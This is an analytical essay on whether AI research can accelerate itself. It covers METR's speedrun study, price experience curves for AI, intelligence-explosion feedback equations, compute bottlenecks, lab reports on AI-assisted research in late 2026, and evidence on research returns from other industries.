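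METR asked two leading contestants how long they had worked on six of their records. They reported a total of 142 hours for a combined improvement of 9.8%. METR then used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, and scaled the estimates up because they were lower than the contestants' own. By this method, records since early 2025 took about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

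Surprisingly, the cost of a 1% improvement hardly changed while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Taken literally, this means a β of about zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. A β of 0.5 would have raised the cost by only 41% over one doubling of speed, an increase that could easily be missed with estimates this rough.

A β near zero doesn't mean that r was very large during the contest. METR estimates that total human effort cost about $250,000, of which about the first $50,000 paid for the earliest 18 records. Since then, cumulative effort has doubled about 2.3 times and training speed about 1.2 times, so the slope over that period is roughly 0.5. At the $250,000 total, the slope is about one, because another $2,500, or 1% of the total, buys a 1% improvement. If each 1% improvement keeps costing $2,500, the slope will keep rising, because each doubling of effort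 will buy more of these improvements than the last.

This calculation counts only work done for the contest. Much of the early progress came from outside ideas, and a 1% improvement cost only about $200 while contestants were catching up with existing research. Across all the records, METR found that invented improvements took about eight times as much work per 1% as borrowed ones. If the calculation also counted the earlier research behind the borrowed ideas, total work would have grown by a smaller percentage during the contest, and the slope would be higher.

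Compute seems to have mattered less here than it does for large models. The two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, and one told METR that ideas were the bottleneck. Compute mattered less partly because each test takes minutes, so the contest can't show the returns when each test needs a large training run.

METR also had six AI models work on the contest by themselves, starting from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each to spend on running the model and its experiments. METR defines a model's expenditure horizon as the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. The model achieves more than people only on smaller budgets. The horizon was $3,300 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while two older models made no real progress.

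The two best models made training about 1% to 1.5% faster, equivalent to one or two human records. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth 50% to 60% of that gain and rejected others as too closely fitted to the exact target. METR thinks a better setup would have cut the models' costs, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of spending in most runs. But METR thinks it probably wouldn't have raised the largest gain the models could find.

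The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400 if each 1% improvement by people cost $10,000, but only $120 if it cost $1,000. The study tested models only on their own, so it didn't measure how much more a person could achieve with a model's help.

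## Does AI have an experience curve of its own?

The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen quickly while total use has grown even faster, so we can draw an experience curve for AI. Based on published prices and usage figures, its exponent, w, is somewhere between 0.4 and 1.5, which means a learning rate of 24% to 65%. The data are too poor to narrow this range much.

An experience curve relates cost to cumulative output, but people also use the term "learning curve" for two other relations in AI. One is a scaling law, in which a model's error falls as its training data or compute grows. The other is the fall in the price of a fixed level of ability, measured against time rather than output.

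### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's error, called its loss, is higher when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the loss by 3.4% (2^(−0.05) is 0.966), and ten times as much compute cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss would take 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

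In 2022 researchers at DeepMind added a floor to the formula, because even a perfect model couldn't always guess the next word. Their estimates imply that the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 10% with each doubling of compute. A small drop in loss can make a model much more useful, so these percentages aren't comparable with learning rates for cost.

The formula has the same form as Wright's law, but compute here means the amount used in one training run, not the total everyone has ever used. A laboratory could train its largest model first and its smallest last and get the same curve. If it trained a hundred models of the same size by the same method, the last would have about the same loss as the first, whereas the hundredth airplane from a factory takes far less labor than the first. A scaling law can therefore hold even if developers learn nothing from one model to the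 next.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token mostly dropped during one short stretch of training, at different times for different tokens, and these drops added up to the smooth decline in total loss. This resembles Forethought's explanation for returns to research, in which a field's problems vary enormously in difficulty, but here the power law comes from the text and the training method.

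When researchers find a better method, the scaling law itself changes. Epoch AI describes two ways this can happen: the line relating capability to compute shifts, so that every level of capability takes less compute, or it becomes steeper. Estimates of training efficiency are meant to measure these changes, which are better evidence that an industry is learning than gains from using more compute with the same method.

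### The price of a fixed level of ability

The most careful price estimates come from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running each model on a set of test questions by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. Counting tokens matters because a newer model may cost less per token but generate many more tokens before it answers. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value.

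Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens and partly to leaving out the earliest years. Even in their own data, the price of scoring in the highest range on a science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

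Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports much slower price falls. The price of models that cost less than $0.50 per million tokens halved every 1.10 years, and the price of those between $0.50 and $5 halved every 1.55 years. Du sorts the models by price, so a model that becomes much cheaper moves into the tier below instead of lowering the average in its own. This method probably understates how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls.

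Only part of the decline comes from better software. To isolate that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so competition keeps profit margins thin. After they also removed the effect of falling hardware prices, a decline of about 3-fold a year remained.

### A rough exponent

An experience curve also needs a figure for cumulative output. Google is one of the few large providers to publish how many tokens its models process. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), gave monthly totals of 9.7 trillion in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later, and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports monthly totals of 980 trillion in June 2025 and 1,300 trillion that autumn.

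If use grew at a steady percentage rate between these points, Google had processed about 8,000 trillion tokens by November 2025. It hasn't published a total for the years before May 2024. That total would be about 30 trillion if use had already been growing as fast as it did over the following year, or nearly 120 trillion if it equaled a full year at the May 2024 rate. Cumulative tokens therefore doubled six to eight times in the 18 months from May 2024. Falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the price of a fixed score halved 3.5 to 5 times over the same period. Dividing halvings by doublings gives a w of 0.4 to 0.8.

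Other measures of output grew more slowly, which makes the curve steeper. Token consumption grew by 450% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to analysts at the consultancy Bain (Fortune, 2026). The number of tokens that outside developers buy directly from Google rose from 7 billion a minute to nearly 32 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to figures compiled in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Output could also mean computing power, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

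The table divides the same price declines by each of these growth rates. Its last three rows assume that cumulative output grew as fast as current output, which is true only when growth is steady. The periods don't match exactly either.

| Measure of output | Growth each year | w, if price falls 5- to 10-fold a year | w, without hardware and margins (3-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens processed by Google, cumulative | 17- to 42-fold | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
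| Tokens consumed, according to Bain | 5.5-fold | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Tokens Google sells directly to developers | 4.6-fold | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.8 to 2.5 | 1.2 |

When output is measured in tokens, the exponent could be above or below one, but it is below one in every row once hardware and profit margins are removed. The exponent stays above one when output is measured in computing power. The choice of unit matters as much here as it did for computer chips, where counting chips instead of transistors more than doubled the exponent.

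Google's total probably grew faster than the industry's, so the first row may be too low. Direct sales to developers made up only about a quarter of Google's tokens in May 2026, and much of the rest came from adding AI to products that already had billions of users, such as Search. Google's share of the questions Americans put to seven AI assistants also rose from 17% to 30% in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm Comscore cited by Rijo.

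A learning curve for Google alone avoids this problem. In the *Q4 earnings call* in early 2026, Pichai said the company had cut the unit cost of running its Gemini models by 78% over 2025. This is a cost, not a price, so profit margins don't affect it. Google's cumulative tokens grew 10- to 30-fold that year, depending on how use is assumed to have risen between the published figures. This gives a w of 0.4 to 0.7. But Pichai didn't define the unit, and the company replaced its leading models during the year.

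By Sahal's formula, trends like these would give the same exponents even if running models taught nobody how to run them more cheaply.

### What distorts the estimate

Better hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, and some of that improvement comes from the chip industry's own research and experience. Pichai (2026) says in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Google's latest chip for running models delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the one before it. Du, by contrast, attributes almost none of the fall in token prices to hardware and slightly more than all of it to a residual, which he interprets as better software. But the residual also includes everything else the calculation leaves out, such as lower profit margins, and Du argues that a price war sped up the decline from May 2024.

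Margins can shrink suddenly. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its reasoning model R1 for $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for its own, o1. Du takes the difference as a sign of OpenAI's market power. DeepSeek's model may also have been cheaper to run, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from prices alone. If AI is going through a shakeout like the one in solar modules, a slope based on prices will be too steep until the shakeout ends.

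Distillation, the training of small models on the outputs of large ones, is harder to adjust for. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that it explains most of the 3-fold yearly decline in price that remains after removing the effects of hardware and margins. As the largest models improve, the small ones trained on them improve too, and soon reach scores that used to require a much bigger model. The price of using the small model may cover little of what it cost to develop the large one. If the paper is right, the price of a fixed ability falls mainly because companies spend more on research and training, and only slightly because they gain practice in serving customers.

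Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning. A customer who always buys the best model would see costs rise with cumulative output, much like the buyers of Indian goods whose makers kept moving to better versions.

This also means the price and the token count describe different products. The price is for a level of ability that was impressive a year or two ago, while many of the tokens come from newer models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, has processed three times as many tokens a day as the model it replaced.

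A token isn't a stable unit of output either. The Decoder argues that Google's totals mostly reflect computing effort, since models now use far more tokens for each request. If the average answer took twice as many tokens as a year earlier, the 4.6-fold growth in Google's sales to developers would be only 2.3-fold growth in answers, and w would rise from 1.1–1.5 to 1.9–2.8.

Cheaper tokens also attract more use, the problem Nordhaus raised for experience curves in general. Bain found that the cost of a token halved in the same year that consumption grew 5.5-fold, which gives a w of 0.41 per token. In Nordhaus's model, the same slope would appear without any learning if demand had a price elasticity of about 2.5 and nothing else was increasing it. Much of the growth in AI use surely has other causes, such as better models, but nobody has separated their effects from the effect of lower prices.

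Providers could still learn from how their models are used. Pichai says that Google's own programmers used its models heavily, which created a feedback loop that helped improve Gemini 3.5. Output could plausibly cause progress this way, but the claim comes from a product launch and he gives no estimate of the effect.

Finally, output has doubled many times, but the detailed price data cover only about a year and a half, compared with 38 years for transistors. Even within that time, the slope doesn't look steady. Du's index of how much quality the best-value models offer for their price rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year. Token use kept growing several-fold, so a slope fitted to 2024 would have predicted 2025 poorly.

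### A published figure

The price studies by Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI and Du all relate prices to the date, so none contains an experience curve. In a Milken Institute conference transcript (2026), a speaker on a panel about financial manias gave a figure based on Wright's law, saying that AI costs, for hardware and software combined, fall by 54% with each cumulative doubling. That corresponds to a w of 1.12, which is within the range calculated here from tokens.

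The agreement means little, because the range is so wide. The speaker described the quantity that doubles as "data per unit of computing power", which sounds more like a measure of efficiency than a count of output. The speaker also gave no dates or data, so nobody can check whether the 54% is an experience curve in the usual sense.

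## What would happen if AI did the research and r were above one?

Software would improve faster and faster, even if nobody added more chips. Each gain in efficiency would let the same hardware run more AI researchers, and the extra researchers would more than make up for improvements getting harder to find. If r were below one, they wouldn't, and progress would slow down.

Forethought illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one researcher, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months, but if it takes three, they will need only a month and a half. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

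### The feedback condition

The general condition comes from the research equation, with S^λ in place of S to allow for duplicated work:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

Here A is the efficiency of running AI systems. If those systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c, the number that can work at once is proportional to their efficiency, so research effort S equals c × A. Substituting this gives

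growth rate of A = α × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r, or λ/β, is above one. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes

2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, λ is 1 and the factor is simply 2^(1/r − 1). The table starts from a first doubling that takes one month.

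| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 days |

When r is 3, even infinitely many doublings would take only 82 days, so the formula gives infinite efficiency by then. Economists call this a singularity. No real technology can be infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop applying at some point.

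For a given r, duplicated work makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last when r is 3, and 16% more when r is 0.7.

### A fast start either way

Progress could still be very fast for a while with r below one. If r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to a year of recent progress in leading AI systems from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. The second year would bring only about a fourfold gain.

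The burst happens because the number of researchers suddenly increases. Training a leading model takes so much compute that the same chips can afterward run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. In their follow-up paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labor 900-fold. They expect software progress to speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

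That is far less than 900, because the copies would duplicate some work and have to share compute for experiments. Duplication alone could explain most of the difference. If λ were 0.39, as estimated for the chess engine Stockfish, 900 times the effort would speed up progress only 14-fold.

### Is r above one?

In the first Forethought report, Eth and Davidson estimate that r is 1 to 4 under recent conditions. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to account for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training, each of which might double it. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stops growing. They conclude that progress is fairly likely to accelerate on fixed hardware, but they aren't confident.

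Epoch AI is more cautious, although both groups rely heavily on the same estimates. It gives the most weight to the estimate for Stockfish, where r is slightly below one, and suspects that software progress may require ever more hardware. It therefore sees no strong evidence that software progress could keep accelerating without more hardware, though it doesn't rule this out.

The main disagreement is about how much of past software progress came from people thinking and how much from the growing amount of compute they had for experiments. If the progress came mostly from growing compute, adding millions of AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve much less than we would predict from the historical r.

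### Can labor replace compute?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this question with a model in which research needs both labor and compute. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

If σ is above one, a laboratory with plenty of labor can manage with little compute, for example by designing its experiments more carefully. The condition for acceleration is still that r exceeds one. If σ is below one, extra labor eventually adds almost nothing, because researchers have no compute left to test their ideas. Software progress can then accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

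If σ is exactly one, r multiplied by labor's share of research must exceed one. In the OpenAI figures used earlier, compute made up about two-thirds of research spending, which would leave labor with a third and raise the threshold for r to 3. The same figures gave an r of only 0.96.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they could measure how far the companies shifted toward it. For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labor and compute are good substitutes.

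They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labor can't replace large experiments at all.

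The two estimates have opposite implications, and both have serious weaknesses. If the first version were right, accounting for the size of leading models shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed completely. The second depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they used a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

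Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given kind. But the number of experiments won't rise if they have to use models as capable as the leading ones, because developers will use the same gain to train more capable models.

AI researchers could get around this bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so this works at least some of the time. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments only raises the number of useful experiments at the start. To remove the bottleneck, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

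AI researchers seem to think that compute matters less than its share of spending suggests. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, in which researchers expected to work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If compute had a weight of two-thirds and no work were duplicated, they would work almost 80% more slowly. But these are guesses about human teams with less compute, whose situation is very different from that of a laboratory with 900 times the labor.

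### Training takes time

Even with enough compute, developers may need months to train each new model. At an r of 3, the formula implies that the eleventh software doubling would take about seven hours. Progress could be that fast only if training became extremely short or unnecessary.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economic models make a singularity look too easy for this reason. The paper focuses on how long the feedback loop takes to get from one generation of AI to the next, and finds that a singularity is impossible unless that time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, suppose each generation takes two months, and efficiency improves 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second, 8-fold in the third, and so on. Efficiency would rise about two-million-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite.

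Forethought thinks that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they might finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. They could also improve an existing system with short additional training or better tools and instructions, instead of retraining it from scratch. It isn't clear how much these methods could improve a system before developers needed to train a new model.

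### How far away are the limits?

Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the limit is just above human ability. They expect that training the first AI systems that can do all AI research will take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for greater efficiency.

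Davidson and Houlden put the limit between a million and 10 quadrillion (10^16) times the efficiency of those first systems and call this their most uncertain estimate. In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit.

This makes a big difference when r starts only slightly above one. With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 and a limit of 10 billion times the starting efficiency, r drops below one after six doublings, or a 64-fold gain. If the first doubling took a month and no work were duplicated, the doubling time would never fall below about 20 days. Software would keep improving long after those six doublings, but more and more slowly. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r might fall faster or more slowly than this.

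After running the model with many combinations of assumptions, they estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent rate within one year, and a 20% chance that they would produce ten years' worth. The recent rate includes gains from both software and compute, and three years of progress at that rate is equivalent to about a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. Much of the progress within that one year would come from the initial burst, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on r being above one.

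### Adding hardware and the wider economy

Assuming fixed hardware is deliberately strict, because AI companies would probably keep buying chips. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency earned a company enough money to double its chips. Research effort would then quadruple each time efficiency doubled, and progress would accelerate if r were above 0.5. If the company could afford only 20% more chips each time, the threshold would be about 0.8.

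In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model these wider effects with two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps others, and a larger economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. In a simple simulation that matches trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

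Epoch AI agrees that explosive growth is easier to reach with hardware and software together than with software alone. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and some tasks will be hard to automate, but Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't change their result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly automation spreads outside software, where reaching even 5% may take a long time.

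### What laboratories reported in late 2026

Google's October 2026 safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, describes parts of the company's AI research as automated. AI agents write most of Google's production code and fix bugs, but people must still review every change before submission, according to *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Google's leaders went further. The same month, cofounder Sergey Brin said that AI development at the company was speeding up and that its models had begun to help build their successors. He cited the Flash models that Google released before Gemini 4 as evidence, 凤凰网 reports. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu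 didn't say that the process runs by itself, Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but the number of releases is a poor measure of progress.

It is hard to tell from these statements how much progress has sped up, if at all. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham explain that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. Steady progress may also require increasing research effort as improvements get harder to find. AI could supply that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making progress any faster.

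There is stronger evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

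Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

The main evidence is an index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found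 most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But a doubling of pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, because a large one-time increase in research labor from AI can double the pace even if r is below one. With a λ of 0.5, for instance, doubling the pace would take four times the research effort. Anthropic was also using more compute over time, so we can't tell from its record how fast software would improve on fixed hardware.

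The feedback equation also assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether leading models could independently invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human researchers' improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

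AI laboratories have published more about how much they use AI than about what that use achieves. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. To estimate r, one would also need to know how much OpenAI's software improved over those months and how much compute its researchers had for experiments.

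## Does evidence from other industries transfer to machine learning?

Evidence from other industries transfers only in part. Many technologies gain a roughly constant number of doublings in efficiency each time research doubles, and AI software probably follows a similar pattern over the range observed so far. But that number varies so much between fields that we can't simply apply another field's number to AI. Evidence from other fields is still useful because direct estimates of r for AI are too imprecise to settle whether it is above one.

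### Is the shape the same?

Most models of AI doing its own research assume that efficiency follows a power law in cumulative research. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption in an appendix to their report for Forethought, citing experience curves, economic growth, trends in AI and a theory about research problems. They describe most of this support as speculative or indirect, and consider the assumption one of the more likely places for a mistake that could overturn their analysis.

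Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experience curves relate cost to output, not research, and are usually attributed to practice. They think a similar principle probably applies to research. Their best examples are transistors and solar panels, because research spending on both grew exponentially along with output. But any two steady exponential trends form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, as transistor costs and beer output do, so the line is weak evidence that research caused the improvement.

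The evidence from economic growth has the same weakness. A better test is whether progress speeds up or slows down when research does. The data for the chess engine Stockfish come closest to such a test, and they link progress to research more clearly than the US productivity data do.

### Problems of every difficulty

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued from theory rather than trends that fields with many different problems tend to have logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total effort adds roughly the same benefit. He assumes that the difficulty of problems varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average as valuable as easier ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the rest.

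Returns are roughly logarithmic whether researchers start with the most worthwhile problems, start with the easiest, or work on all of them equally. In one simulation, researchers divided their effort equally among 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the value of extra work would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort. In the simulation, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because researchers had solved 81 problems by then and could concentrate on the other 19. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

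Logarithmic returns produce a power law only if the benefits multiply, so that each improvement adds a fixed percentage. If each improvement adds a fixed amount instead, the percentage gain shrinks with every doubling of research. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt notes that new drugs have arrived at a roughly steady pace in the United States while research spending has grown exponentially. That pattern fits logarithmic returns but not a power law. His derivation of the experience curve assumes both that benefits multiply and that the effort a producer puts into learning is proportional to its output.

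AI fits these assumptions only loosely. In experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the gains from separate improvements overlapped instead of fully multiplying. More seriously, most of the progress came from transformers and a better division of compute. They estimate that efficiency doubled 11.7 times between 2012 and 2023, and that all the other improvements they counted contributed only 1.4 of those doublings. Epoch AI also thinks that a handful of changes whose benefits grow with scale may explain much of the measured progress. Because the slope depends so heavily on a few breakthroughs, it is a poor guide to progress over the next decade.

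The theory also breaks down near the beginning of a field, when returns may be better than logarithmic, and near the end, when they may be worse. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors may not measure progress well, but if machine learning still counts as a new field, its returns could get worse as it matures.

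A curve with a different shape could fit the same historical data but predict very different future progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Progress then keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite in finite time, whereas under a power law with r above one it would.

A power law and a logarithmic curve can be hard to tell apart at first. Chan and colleagues average three sets of estimates for AI and calculate that each doubling of efficiency would make progress about 31% faster. Under that power law, progress would be about 15 times as fast after ten doublings as at the start. If the speed of progress instead rose with the logarithm of efficiency, starting from an efficiency of two, it would be 11 times as fast. After twenty doublings, progress would be about 220 times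 as fast under the power law and 21 times as fast under the logarithm. A power law is therefore a reasonable assumption for the first several doublings, but a much riskier one for the twentieth.

### Which fields resemble AI?

The slope of the curve is harder to transfer to machine learning than its shape. The earlier estimates put r at about 0.3 for the whole US economy, below 0.5 for farming, and about 5 for chips. Comparing AI with an average field therefore suggests an r well below one, and comparing it with chips suggests an r well above one.

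Chips are a reasonable comparison for AI in some ways, since both process information and their designers can often improve one part at a time. But chipmakers could keep shrinking the features on each chip, an unusual advantage with no obvious equivalent for software on fixed hardware. Chips also improved much faster than most industries' products, so choosing them as the comparison because AI seems to be improving quickly partly assumes the answer.

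Other software may be a better comparison, although estimates of r range from 0.83 for Stockfish to 3.5 for logic solvers. Forethought also gives a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4.

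Eth and Davidson rightly advise particular caution about this figure. Nearly half of the algorithm classes hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. The median class is just outside the group that hardly improved, so if a few more classes had stagnated, the same method would have given an r near zero.

Some estimates for AI already take other fields into account. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate from 1.7 to 1.2, partly because returns diminish faster in most fields and software may come to resemble those fields. Adjusting the 1.2 again for the same reason would count that evidence twice.

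Researchers also borrow other parameters for AI from the wider economy, and the choice of value can matter a great deal. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how far insight can replace experiments in AI research. By the essay's calculation, if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes its value for a related elasticity, 0.61, from an economic model of automation. With equal weights on the two inputs, that value would limit the speed-up to about threefold.

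### A worked update

The calculation below illustrates how far evidence from other fields should change an estimate for AI. It starts from a judgment, so the results aren't a forecast.

Suppose that before seeing any AI data, we guess that r is around 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1 on the natural logarithmic scale. This means that about two-thirds of fields have an r between 0.1 and 0.9, and 14% have one above 1. The estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its standard deviation on the same scale is

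ln(2.4 / 0.8) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.334

Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its standard deviation squared. The starting guess gets 1/1.1², or 0.83, and the estimate gets 1/0.334², or 8.97. The guess therefore has about 8% of the total weight, and the combined median is

exp(0.084 × ln 0.3 + 0.916 × ln 1.4) = 1.23

The chance that r is above one is 74%, compared with 84% from the estimate alone.

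Suppose that the estimate's true error is twice as large. The estimate's weight then falls by a factor of four, to 2.24, and the starting guess's share of the total weight rises to 27%. The median drops to 0.92, and the chance that r is above one drops to 45%.

The table adds a second starting guess, 2, which is about the geometric mean for chips, logic solvers, linear programming and Stockfish. This guess has the same standard deviation as the first, 1.1.

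| Starting guess for r | Chance that r > 1 before the AI estimate | With the published error | With twice the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 69% |
| 0.3, as in most fields | 14% | 74% | 45% |
| 2, as in chips and other software | 74% | 87% | 78% |

Choosing one comparison over the other changes the result by 13 percentage points with the published error and by 33 points with twice that error. Evidence from other industries therefore matters most when the measurements for AI are poor. If someone measured r for AI precisely, the data on crops and chips would hardly affect the result.

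Doubling the error is reasonable because the published range doesn't account for the problems with counting authors or with using training efficiency in place of the efficiency of running AI researchers. Erdil and colleagues, who made the estimate, warn that statistical methods can't fully solve such problems.

Other estimates for AI are just as sensitive to the assumed error. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21. Combining this estimate with the starting guess of 0.3 gives a 93% chance that r is above one, but doubling the error lowers that chance to 60%.

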